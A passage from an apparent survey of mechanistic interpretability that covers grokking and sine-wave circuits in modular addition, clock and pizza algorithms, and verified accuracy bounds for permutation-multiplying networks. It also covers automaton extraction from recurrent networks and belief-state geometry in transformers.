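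Vikrant Varma and colleagues developed this into a theory of competing circuits in 2023. Weight decay favours the more efficient circuit, meaning the one that produces larger logits for the same total size of weights. The theory predicted two new effects, which experiments then confirmed (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). In ungrokking, a network that generalises goes back to memorising when it trains further on too little data. In semi-grokking, the delayed jump reaches only partial accuracy.

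A weakness of the progress measures is that they depend on the key frequencies of the finished network, so researchers can compute them only after grokking has happened. Nanda and colleagues had no way to predict when grokking would happen.

### Structure before generalisation

In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) avoided this problem by reading the frequencies from the unfinished network itself. The networks have one hidden layer of 256 ReLU units and no attention, and they add modulo 97. For each hidden unit, Swaroop kept only the strongest frequency and its phases (how far each wave is shifted), then built a new network from ideal waves with those frequencies and phases.

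When a network first reached 99% accuracy on its training pairs, it got essentially none of the unseen pairs right, but the network rebuilt from it got about 85% of them right. Swaroop also trained networks with 30% of the labels replaced by wrong ones. These never learned to generalise and scored 0.40% on unseen pairs, but the rebuilt versions scored 95.8%. Rebuilding from random weights gives about 1%, which is chance, so the template alone cannot account for the result.

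Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already there. This may be slightly too strong, because the frequencies and phases were in place early but the balance between units was not. To rebuild the network from the memorisation stage, Swaroop supplied the shape of the waves and gave every unit the same strength, though the real network had neither at that stage. When Swaroop kept the network's own amplitudes and biases instead, the rebuilt versions scored only 37% to 63%.

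Unlike the network Nanda and colleagues studied, these networks have input weights that are close to square waves, which jump between a positive and a negative value. This allows a nearly discrete description. If each of the two inputs contributes either +1 or −1 to a hidden unit, their sum is 2, 0 or −2, and ReLU leaves the unit active only when both are +1. The unit then computes a logical AND of two yes-or-no conditions, each of which holds for about half of the numbers. When Swaroop made the output weights two-valued as well, the versions rebuilt from networks fully trained without label noise still got 98.4% of unseen pairs right. The discrete description is approximate. It replaces some 74,000 weights with about 1,000 numbers, a frequency and three phases for each of 256 units, but is still longer than the formula with five cosines.

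*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why each unit settles on a single frequency. A unit's random starting weights contain every frequency. The frequency that starts out strongest, with the best-aligned input and output phases, grows fastest and comes to dominate the unit's weights. The paper proves this for small starting weights and units that square their input, and reports the same single-frequency pattern in ReLU networks.

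Their account of grokking also has three stages, but they differ from those of Nanda and colleagues. During memorisation, the network already builds a distorted version of the sine-wave solution. In the next stage, the total size of the weights keeps growing while weight decay removes the weaker frequencies from each unit, and the test loss drops sharply. Weight decay then dominates and slowly brings test accuracy close to 100%. In the network of Nanda and colleagues, the total size of the weights was already falling while the circuit formed. The order of events evidently depends on the network and the training settings.

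*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) derives the sine shape of the waves from the training data. For a fixed a, the correct answer is always b shifted by a places. Shifting a wave changes its phase but not its frequency, so early in training each frequency grows or shrinks independently of the others. In this analysis, weight decay sets a threshold that a unit's growth must exceed for the unit to survive.

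They also trained networks with 10% random labels under four strengths of weight decay. With no weight decay, the networks memorised everything and failed on unseen pairs. At the weakest nonzero strength, they got nearly every unseen pair right and still reproduced nearly all the random labels. At the second-highest strength, they generalised and did not reproduce the random labels, and at the highest they did not learn. The result at the weakest nonzero strength shows that a network can generalise without losing what it has memorised, so cleanup is not essential to generalisation.

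The circuit also does not have to shrink to a small part of the network. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rule, the method that turns errors into weight changes. With a standard rule, the first hidden layer of 256 units used the equivalent of about 154, judging by the size of their outgoing weights. When the researchers rescaled the error signals to be the same size for every unit, the layer used about 254. Both versions grokked, with test accuracies of 99.8% and 97.6%, and tests indicated that both used the same sine-wave method. Deleting units harmed the spread-out circuits less, but the concentrated ones adapted to subtraction about twice as fast.

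The gradual build-up that Nanda and colleagues found has held up well, as has the importance of weight decay in networks trained like theirs. But only some networks follow the sequence of memorising, forming a circuit and cleaning up.

### The pizza variant

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, gave the method of adding angles its usual name, the clock algorithm. They then trained a network whose attention is constant, so that it can only average the information about a and b. With numbers on a circle, averaging gives the midpoint between two points:

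½(cos(wa) + cos(wb), sin(wa) + sin(wb)) = cos(w(a−b)/2)·(cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The midpoint lies inside the circle, either at half the answer's angle or directly opposite. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so each answer corresponds to a pair of opposite slices, as in a pizza. The network has to double the midpoint's angle to find the answer, and doubling also makes the two opposite directions coincide.

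Doubling an angle does not require multiplying two inputs, because absolute values almost suffice. For any angle t, |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. More exactly, cos 2t is this difference times |cos t| + |sin t|, a factor that always lies between 1 and 1.42. Two ReLU units can compute an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The resulting logit is

|cos(w(a−b)/2)|·cos(w(a+b−c)).

The second factor is the clock's score. The first factor weakens that score as a and b get further apart on the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre but have different sums, so the sum can't be worked out from the midpoint. Using several frequencies helps because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

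Zhong and colleagues tested whether networks that add modulo 59 only average their two inputs, *a* and *b*. If a network does this, a small change to the embedding of *a* affects the logits exactly as the same change to the embedding of *b* does. The similarity of the two effects was 99% in the constant-attention network and 33% in one with ordinary attention. When they reduced the constant-attention network to a single circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its logits and the clock formula about 75%.

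Zhong and colleagues also blended the two architectures in varying proportions. As the proportion of learned attention increased, networks tended to switch fairly sharply from the pizza algorithm to the clock. The switch happened at a higher proportion in wider networks. But only 34% of the one-layer transformers they trained had embeddings that formed clean circles, and the share was 12% or less with two to four layers. In some of the others, the numbers lay along a line or a three-dimensional curve, which they left for later study.

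### The hidden layer as an integral

Zhong and colleagues established that the MLP layer doubles the angle by running it on every input, and did not explain how it does so. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, found an explanation that also supports a bound. They studied constant-attention networks that add modulo 59, in which each of the 512 hidden units responds mainly to one frequency. Unit i has an input phase φᵢ and computes, up to a constant,

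ReLU(cos(w(a−b)/2)·cos(w(a+b)/2 + φᵢ)).

It then adds this value to the logit for c with a weight proportional to cos(wc + ψᵢ), where ψᵢ is its output phase. In the most closely examined network, ψᵢ is almost exactly twice φᵢ, and a straight line fits the relation with R² above 0.99. The input phases φᵢ are spread fairly evenly around the circle.

The doubled phase matters because of this integral:

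∫ ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ))·cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔·cos(w(a+b−c)), for φ from −π to π.

To see why it holds, let θ = φ + w(a+b)/2. The second cosine becomes cos(2θ − w(a+b−c)), which expands into a term with cos 2θ and a term with sin 2θ. ReLU(cos θ) is the same for θ and −θ, so the sine term integrates to zero. That leaves cos(w(a+b−c)) times the integral of cos θ·cos 2θ from −π/2 to π/2, which is ⅔.

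A sum over many units approximates the integral, just as a row of rectangles approximates the area under a curve. Each unit supplies one rectangle. The unit's phase determines where the height is taken, and the size of its weights determines the width. The factor cos(w(a−b)/2) comes out of the sum as |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, which gives the pizza logit.

He et al. provide independent support. ReLU(x) is half of x plus half of |x|, and only the |x| part contributes to the integral. When they replaced ReLU in trained networks with |x| or x², accuracy stayed at 100%, but with x or x³ it fell to about chance.

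Yip and colleagues used the integral to derive an error bound in the style of compact proofs. The part of the integrand that comes from |x| never has a slope steeper than 2, so its value at a distance d from φᵢ differs from the rectangle's height by at most 2d. Adding these differences over all the rectangles, with a correction for phases that are not exactly doubled, bounds the error for every a, b and c at once. The calculation takes one pass through the units and does not run the network on any of the 3,481 pairs. The table gives the results for the four frequencies in this network, as a share of the integral's average size.

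| Frequency | Actual error | Proved bound |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5% | 70% |
| 18 | 3% | 49% |
| 21 | 5% | 54% |
| 22 | 3% | 48% |

A bound below 100% shows that the interpretation contains real information about the layer, which was the aim. But the bounds are 10 to 17 times the actual errors, again because of structureless error. Overlaps between rectangles add too much area, and gaps add too little. These errors largely cancel in the network, but Yip and colleagues did not find a computationally efficient way to account for the cancellation. The bounds are also far from guaranteeing the network's answers, since an error of half the typical score could easily change which logit is largest.

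The interpretation fits some networks better than others. Of 151 networks trained from different random seeds, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every unit, and 78 of those had closely doubled phases at every key frequency.

Yip and colleagues also found that, over the whole network, the clock formula explained 98% of the variance in the logits and the pizza formula only 86%, although a network with constant attention should not be able to run the clock algorithm. They traced this to a weaker second wave in each unit, at twice the main frequency, which adds a term proportional to −cos(w(a−b))·cos(w(a+b−c)) to the logits. When a and b are opposite each other on the circle, the pizza logit vanishes, but cos(w(a−b)) is −1, so the extra term favours the correct answer. The second wave therefore compensates where the pizza logit is weak, which makes the total resemble the clock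 algorithm's output.

### One algorithm or several

Zhong and colleagues took their results as evidence that the same task and data can lead to quite different algorithms. McCracken and colleagues disagree. They trained MLPs and transformers of one to four layers, including both of Zhong and colleagues' architectures, and examined the input to each hidden unit's ReLU. In the first layer, this input was nearly always the sum of a wave in *a* and a wave in *b* with the same frequency. In most settings, they could replace these units with fitted waves and keep the accuracy at 100%.

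McCracken and colleagues regard all these networks as versions of one abstract algorithm, modelled on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem lets one add modulo 91 by working modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately. If the answer leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10, the only such number from 0 to 90. A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors to use in this way, so instead of sets of numbers with equal remainders, they use "approximate cosets", which are runs of neighbouring numbers on the circle for some frequency. Each unit responds to answers in such a run, and combining several frequencies singles out one answer.

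The comparison with the theorem is loose for prime moduli. A single wave is positive on about half of the numbers, but only one number in seven leaves a given remainder modulo 7. The comparison is closer for composite moduli. With modulus 66, all the architectures tended to use frequencies that share a factor with 66, for which the sets are exact. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say how many units each frequency needs, or why networks with learned embeddings or extra layers use only a few frequencies when simpler ones use all of them.

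In a follow-up from the same group, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined one trained clock network and one trained pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released. They took all the hidden units of one frequency together and looked at the shape their inputs trace out over all pairs (a, b). In both networks the shape was a flat disc, which is what adding two points on a circle produces, whereas a true clock would give a circle. The units in both networks also respond most strongly when a and b are close together, which was supposed to be characteristic of the pizza. The exception was an MLP that receives the two embeddings side by side instead of added together. Its units trace out a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with one circle for a and another for b.

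They conclude that the clock does not occur naturally. Yip and colleagues' puzzle makes this more plausible, because it shows that a network that only averages its inputs can produce clock-like logits. Logits are therefore poor evidence about the mechanism. Sager and colleagues still treat the pizza as a separate algorithm and report that their networks do not use it, but their checks rely partly on fitting a formula to the logits.

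The evidence now seems to favor a single family of methods over two unrelated algorithms. The networks that these groups studied in detail represent numbers with waves of a few or many frequencies, combine a wave in a with a wave in b, and add up scores that peak at the correct answer. They differ in what attention contributes and in how they handle numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The 33% similarity that Zhong and colleagues measured in their network with ordinary attention still needs explaining, because it means that this network does more than take an average. The embeddings that did not form clean circles also need explaining, though hidden units may turn out to be more regular.

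A shared abstract algorithm would make it easier to recognise the mechanism in a new network, but it would not provide a proof about that network. Yip and colleagues' bound depends on how evenly the phases are spaced and how closely the output phases match twice the input phases. The abstract description leaves out both quantities, which vary from one random seed to the next.

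## Multiplying permutations: rival explanations tested by proof

Two teams reverse-engineered the same kind of network, trained to multiply permutations, and published incompatible algorithms for it, each with evidence from ablations. A third team then turned explanations into proofs to see which would support a bound on accuracy.

A permutation is a reordering. Swapping the first two letters of ABC gives BAC, and then reversing the row gives CAB. Reversing first and then swapping gives CBA and then BCA, so the order of the two steps matters. The networks combined permutations of five objects. There are 120 of these, so the full table of products has 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries. Below, the product xy means doing y first and then x.

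The permutations form a group, which is a set of operations where combining any two, or undoing any one, gives another member of the set. The numbers from 0 to 112 also form a group under addition modulo 113.

The network has a single hidden layer of 128 ReLU units and no attention. Each unit adds a number that depends on x to a number that depends on y, applies ReLU, and multiplies the result by an output weight for each candidate answer z:

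logit(z) = Σᵢ uᵢ(z)·ReLU(lᵢ(x) + rᵢ(y))

Some versions also add a bias for each answer. When trained on 40% of the table, these networks memorise first and grok later, like the networks trained on addition. To explain one completely, a researcher has to work out what the functions l, r and u are and why the sum is largest when z = xy.

### Matrices or cosets

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) used representations to generalise the sine-wave method for modular addition. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to every permutation so that multiplying the matrices for two permutations gives the matrix for their combination: ρ(x)ρ(y) = ρ(xy).

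The sign representation assigns each permutation a single number, which is +1 if the permutation can be built from an even number of swaps of two objects and −1 if it takes an odd number. The standard representation assigns each permutation a 4 × 4 matrix. It comes from the 5 × 5 matrices that reorder a list of five numbers, after removing the list's average, which reordering never changes. Both representations are irreducible, meaning they do not split into smaller ones. The group has seven irreducible representations, which correspond to the frequencies in modular addition.

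In the algorithm Chughtai and colleagues proposed, the input weights supply ρ(x) and ρ(y), and the hidden layer multiplies them to get ρ(xy). The output layer then scores each z by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(xy)ρ(z⁻¹), where z⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes z. In the standard representation, this trace is the number of objects that xyz⁻¹ leaves in place, minus one. It is 4 for the correct z and at most 2 for any other.

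They examined one network in detail. The traces for the sign and standard representations explained 84.8% of the variance in its logits, and replacing the logits with this approximation lowered the test loss by 70%. The evidence for matrix multiplication was less direct. In the hidden units that used the standard representation, terms in ρ(xy) made up only 11.3% of the variance, and most of the rest depended on x alone or y alone. But removing the ρ(xy) terms raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Removing the other terms made no difference.

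Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained 128 networks on the same task and found a pattern that this algorithm does not predict. A unit's input from x usually takes only a few different values, although it could take 120. A subgroup is a subset that is itself a group, such as the 24 permutations that leave the first object where it is. It divides the whole group into equal-sized classes called cosets. In this example there are five, one for each place a permutation can send the first object. By the paper's measure, over 99.2% of the units in these networks, and in 100 more trained on six objects, concentrated on the cosets of some subgroup.

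They concluded that the units detect cosets and multiply matrices only for the sign representation, whose matrices are single numbers. In their main example, the input from x takes the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 on five cosets. The input from y takes the same values, arranged so that the two inputs cancel exactly when xy moves an object from one particular place to another. There are 25 such pairs of places, and knowing which of these moves xy makes is enough to identify it. They could also explain the traces in the logits, because two permutations that share more cosets tend to have a larger trace. Their description is closer to discrete than matrix multiplication is, because each unit contributes to a yes-or-no fact about the answer.

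### Why ablation did not decide

When Stander and colleagues removed the units that did not concentrate on cosets, accuracy stayed the same in 126 of the 128 networks. This result is compatible with both explanations because they pick out largely the same parts of the network.

Stander and colleagues therefore designed more specific interventions. Reversing the sign of one input to the hidden layer reduced accuracy to 0%, while reversing both left it at 100%. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss, a result they considered especially hard to explain by matrix multiplication.

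Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, repeated the interventions on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group has no subgroups except 0 alone and the whole group, so the coset explanation cannot apply. Every intervention changed performance in the same direction as it had in the permutation networks. Reversing one sign gave 0% accuracy, reversing both gave 99.69%, and replacing ReLU with the absolute value cut the loss from 0.0711 to 0.0045. This replacement helps in both tasks because, as in the integral for modular addition, only the absolute-value part of ReLU contributes to the result. The interventions could have refuted the coset explanation, but their results are weak evidence for it because networks without useful cosets respond the same way.

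### Five vectors and twenty-five pairs

Wu and colleagues looked more closely at which combinations of matrix entries each unit uses. They found finite sets of vectors, which they call ρ-sets, that a representation ρ permutes, so multiplying any vector in a set by ρ(x) gives another vector in the same set. For the standard representation of permutations of five objects, the set consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space, one for each object. In a network trained on permutations of four objects, they found vectors that form the corners of a tetrahedron.

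Each ordered pair of vectors b and b′ from the set has its own hidden unit, or several that add up to one. Together they compute

f(z) = −Σ bᵀρ(z)b′ · ReLU(bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′),

where the sum is over all pairs and a is a vector that all the units share.

For the standard representation, we can restate this without matrices. Each of the five places has a number, a₁ to a₅. Suppose x moves an object from place p to place i, and y moves the object in place j to place q. The unit for i and j computes the number of p minus the number of q. If p and q are the same place, xy moves an object from j to i, and the difference is zero. If the difference is positive, xy does not make this move, and the unit lowers the logits of the 24 permutations that do, relative to the others. The example from Stander and colleagues is one of these units, with the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4.

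Adding up the 25 units gives, apart from a constant that is the same for every z,

f(z) = −Σₖ max(0, a_w(k) − aₖ), where w = x⁻¹zy⁻¹

and w(k) is the place to which w sends the object in place k. If z = xy, then w moves nothing and every term is zero. For any other z, w rearranges the five numbers, so the differences a_w(k) − aₖ still add up to zero. If the five numbers are all different, some of these differences are nonzero, so at least one must be positive, and f(z) is lower. The correct answer therefore always wins. Stander and colleagues thought that the network needed extra units to recover the negative values that ReLU discards, but in this formula the 25 pairs are enough.

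The formula is short and mostly discrete. Its only real-valued quantities are the five numbers, which can take any distinct values without changing the answer, though they affect how far the correct answer leads. The closest wrong answers differ from the correct one by a single swap, and its lead over them is the smallest gap between any two of the numbers. The networks also have a small separate circuit for the permutation's sign, which helps rule out these wrong answers because a swap reverses the sign.

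The ρ-sets also explain why Chughtai and colleagues saw networks learn the standard representation more often than the other four-dimensional one. The smallest ρ-set has 5 vectors for the standard representation and 10 for the other, so complete circuits need at least 25 and 100 units respectively.

Both earlier teams were right about individual units. Wu and colleagues proved that a unit's input weights have the ρ-set form exactly when they are both constant on cosets and built from the entries of a single irreducible representation. But neither team had an account of how the units work together. Chughtai and colleagues did not explain how ReLU units multiply matrices, and Stander and colleagues did not specify which values the units should take on each coset.

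Later theory supports part of this picture. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied networks with units that square their input, trained on the whole table. They proved, for any finite group and an approximation to the usual loss, that each unit settles on one irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate, if that is different) and uses rank-one combinations of its entries. In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) equate this rank-one pattern, which also appears in their own construction, with ρ-sets. But He and colleagues' theorem is about single units, and they fully describe how units combine only for groups in which the order of multiplication does not matter.

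Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, used representation theory to predict where training would lead. Before training, they computed the 16-dimensional subspace that the standard representation occupies in the 120-dimensional space. Confining the input embeddings to this subspace from the start reduced the median number of steps before grokking from 64,050 to 150. Networks trained without this restriction all came to favour the standard representation too. For much of their delay before grokking, the part of their logits that reflected the group's structure relied mainly on the permutation's sign, which alone can give at most one correct answer in 60.

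### Building the bound

Wu and colleagues then turned the ρ-set explanation into a verifier like the one Gross and colleagues used for the largest of four numbers. The verifier takes the network's weights and a list that assigns each unit a representation and its vectors. It checks that the representation permutes these vectors, then builds an idealised network that follows the formula exactly. The idealised logits depend only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, so the correct answer leads by the same margin for every pair of inputs, and the verifier can find this margin by running the idealised network on one pair.

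The real network's weights differ somewhat from the idealised ones. Let h be the real network's hidden activations for a pair of inputs, u(z) its output weights for answer z, and β(z) its bias, with h̃, ũ and β̃ for the idealised versions. Then no logit can differ between the two networks by more than

max‖u(z) − ũ(z)‖·‖h‖ + max‖ũ(z)‖·‖h − h̃‖ + max|β(z) − β̃(z)|,

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector and each maximum is over all z. The verifier certifies a pair only if the idealised lead exceeds the possible error on the correct answer plus the possible error on a wrong one. The accuracy bound is the share of pairs that it certifies.

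The inequality covers all 120 answers at once, so the verifier does not have to compute every logit for every pair. Its work therefore grows with the square of the group's size, rather than with the cube as in brute force. But multiplying lengths introduces another form of structureless error, because it allows for the worst case, in which the weight errors line up perfectly with the activations.

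Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Brute-force checking took 2.20 seconds per network and gave an average accuracy of 100%. The ρ-set verifier took 0.75 seconds per network. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, but its lower bound on accuracy was near zero for roughly half of the 100. The coset verifier's bound was zero for every network tested.

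The time saved has no practical value at this size, especially since it doesn't count the work of finding the vectors. Wu and colleagues ran an error-prone clustering procedure several times on each network and kept the result that gave the best bound. This is legitimate because a wrong list cannot produce a false guarantee.

### The networks that did not fit

Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that 45 departed from the formula. In some, the vector a varied from unit to unit, which breaks the symmetry that lets one pair of inputs stand for all. These networks tended to have higher loss and larger weights, and the researchers suspect that training settled on a poor solution. In others, some pairs of vectors had no corresponding unit. Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the full sum with fewer terms, much as a network that adds can approximate an integral,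 but do not fully understand them.

The average bound was 91.7% for the 55 networks that fit the formula and practically zero for the rest. Departures from the formula were also common in other groups, affecting 48% of networks trained on permutations of four objects and 78% of those trained on the even permutations of five.

Yet all 100 networks have the properties that the earlier teams reported, with units that use single irreducible representations and concentrate on cosets. A researcher who checked only these properties would have thought that one explanation covered every network, including the 45 whose method nobody has fully worked out. A complete analysis of one network would not have been enough either, since the same training produced only some networks that fit the formula. Chughtai and colleagues had already warned against generalising from a single network, because the choice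 of representations varied with the random seed.

### Does a failed bound refute an explanation?

The zero bounds show how much the coset explanation leaves unspecified. They do not show that it is false, since the units do concentrate on cosets. The coset verifier has to assume the worst case for everything left unspecified, including most of the detail in the output weights. Stander and colleagues also do not mention the bias, which is large in practice, so Wu and colleagues tested this verifier on networks trained without one. In the example they show, the idealised coset network gives the correct answer a lead, but the possible error is much larger than that lead.

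A better verifier might prove a tighter bound from the same explanation. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stronger than necessary, and that no formal procedure exists for turning an explanation into a bound. They also wrote the verifiers for both their own explanation and its rival, so the comparison was not entirely neutral. They did not report a separate verifier for the matrix-multiplication algorithm.

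They therefore treat a tight bound from a fast verifier as strong evidence for an explanation. A zero bound could mean that the explanation is wrong, that it is incomplete, or that the proof is too crude, and someone has to examine the network to find out which. Examining the 45 networks that did not fit revealed specific departures from the formula. About ten of the networks that did fit also had bounds below 95%, but the crude error estimate seems the likelier cause for those. Wu and colleagues also tried to bound the loss, but got no meaningful result even for networks whose accuracy they had bounded tightly with the same explanation.

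## Tracking a state: finite machines and continuous beliefs

The networks that add numbers or multiply permutations take two inputs and produce one output. In other tasks the input is a sequence of any length, and the network needs a summary of what it has read so far, called a state. In the parity task, for example, the network must determine whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. The state is either "even" or "odd". Reading a 1 switches the state, and reading a 0 leaves it unchanged. This is a finite-state machine, which consists of a finite set of states and a rule that gives the next state for each combination of current state and input symbol. This discrete description covers strings of every length.

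Some tasks have no finite list of states to track. A network that predicts the next symbol of a partly random process may do best by keeping a probability for each condition the process could be in, and those probabilities can take infinitely many values. Whether a trained network has a discrete description therefore depends partly on its task.

### Extracting a finite-state machine

A recurrent network's state is a vector of real numbers. To extract a finite-state machine, one has to decide which vectors count as the same state. An early method divided the range of every unit into equal intervals in advance. Even two intervals per unit divide the state space of a 50-unit network into 2⁵⁰ regions.

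Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, used the network's behaviour to determine the regions. They applied L*, a 1987 algorithm that learns a finite-state machine from two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether a particular string belongs to the language, and they answered it by running the network. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed machine is equivalent to the network and, if not, returns a string on which the two differ. Checking every string is impossible, so they compared the proposed machine with a rougher one, made by grouping the network's state vectors. When the two machines disagreed about a string, they ran the network on it. If the proposed machine was wrong, they gave L* the string as a counterexample. Otherwise the grouping was too coarse, and they split a group.

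The method worked well for small languages. It recovered the correct machine in under two seconds for each of seven standard test languages, and it recovered the original machine exactly in 36 of 54 experiments with randomly generated machines. But it does not guarantee that an extracted machine is equivalent to the network, because two extracted machines can agree with each other and still differ from the network.

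The counterexamples were at least as informative as the machines. One network, trained to recognise simple email addresses, made no mistakes on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the method found that it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. The last machine L* produced for the network had 134 states and did little better than guessing on the training strings. So even when a network seems to perform a task perfectly, a small machine that performs the task may not describe the network.

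### From a network to a Python program

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated the whole process, from training a network to writing its algorithm as a Python program. Their method, MIPS, first searches for the smallest recurrent network that gets perfect test accuracy. It then changes the coordinates of the state vector to make the weights as simple as possible, and examines the states the network visits. If the states form tight clusters, MIPS labels each cluster with a string of bits. If they lie on a grid, even a slanted one with missing points, it labels them with whole numbers. A lookup table over these labels describes the network, and MIPS searches for short formulas that reproduce the table.

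For binary addition, the network reads one digit of each number at a time, starting from the right. About 10,000 state vectors fell into four clusters, which correspond to two bits, the output digit and the carry. If c and d are the two digits, the program's rules are:

output = carry XOR c XOR d

new carry = 1 if carry + c + d > 1, and 0 otherwise

XOR gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. The Python program uses the schoolbook method of addition, and Michaud and colleagues used Dafny, a program-verification tool, to prove that it adds binary numbers of any length. The proof covers only the program. Extending it to the network would also require showing that the state vectors never drift out of their clusters.

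The change of coordinates can make the description much shorter. For example, one network summed the last five numbers it read. Without the change, the program describing it had five variables with starting values such as 198 and 483, and updated them by formulas with no obvious meaning. After the change, the program stored the last five numbers and added them.

Michaud and colleagues tried 62 tasks and got a correct program for 32. They had already dropped every task that their networks failed to learn, so in the other 30 the network worked but the extraction failed. They give two main reasons for these failures. In some networks the states nearly form a grid, but noise puts a few wrong entries in the lookup table, so no short formula fits it. Other networks compute with continuous quantities, as in the tasks that ask for the most frequent number so far. The continuous machine is fully accurate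 on these tasks, but the attempt to make it discrete fails.

Failing to extract a discrete description from a network is only weak evidence that none exists. MIPS succeeded on a running total modulo 3 but failed on modulo 4 through 8, although a machine with at most eight states can compute any of these. The networks may compute these totals in a less tidy way, or the method may be fragile. Michaud and colleagues say that MIPS narrowly failed in many cases, though people have also struggled to explain some very small recurrent networks by hand.

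### Shortcuts in transformers

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so on a long input it can't update a state once per symbol. It can still reach the right state by treating each symbol as a function from states to states. In parity, for example, a 1 swaps "even" and "odd", and a 0 changes nothing. The network can combine these functions in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes seven rounds for 100 symbols. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved that transformers can simulate every finite-state machine this way, with a number of layers that grows as the logarithm of the input's length.

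Many machines need even fewer layers, and parity needs only one. If attention gives every position the same weight, its average is the fraction of 1s, and the network can calculate the number of 1s from that. The MLP layer then only has to output whether that number is odd. Liu and colleagues proved that, for a large class of machines, a fixed number of layers is enough for inputs of any length. One exception is a machine that keeps a running product of permutations of five objects. If a common conjecture in complexity theory is true, no fixed number of layers can do this for inputs of any length at reasonable width and precision.

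Training does find shallow solutions. Liu and colleagues trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 machines, using sequences of 100 symbols. For every machine, the best of 20 runs got more than 99% of the states right on new sequences of the same kind.

The same networks became less accurate on parity when Liu and colleagues made 1s more or less common than in training, and their accuracy fell sharply on longer strings. In 100 random bits, the number of 1s is nearly always between 35 and 65, so an MLP layer that has learned which counts are odd may never have been trained on a count of 90, though a string with 90 1s is no harder for the two-state machine. Recurrent networks kept perfect accuracy in both tests, as did transformers trained to write out each intermediate state, with attention biased towards recent symbols.

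The drop at unusual counts fits the explanation that these transformers count first and then decide whether the count is odd. Liu and colleagues do not claim to have established this from the weights, and they interpreted only a few simple models. If the explanation is right, the two-state machine predicts the network's answers on strings of the training length with usual counts, but it does not describe how the network computes them or predict its answers on other strings. The machine cannot be proved to match the network at every length, because the network gets some longer strings wrong.

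### When the state is a probability distribution

A hidden Markov model is a process that moves at random between states and emits symbols. An observer sees only the symbols. One example, Mess3, has three states, each with its own letter (A, B or C). At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. After this step, it emits its current state's letter with probability 0.85 or each of the other two letters with probability 0.075.

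To predict the next letter as well as possible, an observer who knows these rules keeps a belief state, η, which is a list of the probabilities of the three hidden states. For each letter x there is a 3 × 3 table T⁽ˣ⁾, whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i moves to state j and emits x. After the observer sees x, the new belief is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

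where **1** is a column of ones. The denominator is the probability of seeing x, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the observer starts with no information, so η = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and the first letter is A. Multiplying by T⁽ᴬ⁾ gives (0.283, 0.025, 0.025), whose entries add up to 1/3. Dividing by 1/3 gives the new belief (0.85, 0.075, 0.075).

If the next letter is B, the three entries of ηT⁽ᴮ⁾ are

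0.85 × 0.0675 + 0.075 × 0.00375 + 0.075 × 0.00375 ≈ 0.0579

0.85 × 0.0425 + 0.075 × 0.765 + 0.075 × 0.0425 ≈ 0.0967

0.85 × 0.00375 + 0.075 × 0.00375 + 0.075 × 0.0675 ≈ 0.0085

Dividing them by their sum, about 0.163, gives the belief (0.355, 0.593, 0.052). The second state is now the most likely, but the earlier A still affects the probabilities. If B had come first and A second, the first two probabilities would be swapped, so counting the letters is not enough to determine the belief.

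Longer strings keep producing new beliefs. Each belief can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about each of the three hidden states. The points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The optimal predictor has no finite set of states, so, although it has a short, exact description in one formula and three small tables, a finite machine made by dividing the triangle into regions would only approximate it.

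### Finding beliefs in a transformer

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for these beliefs in a four-layer transformer trained to predict Mess3 from at most ten letters. The training data did not include the hidden states. They computed the correct belief for every input and fitted a linear map to it from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream. The map picked out a plane in which the activations reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the best map sent every point to the centre of the triangle, which shows that a flexible fit could not find the fractal in just any set of activations.

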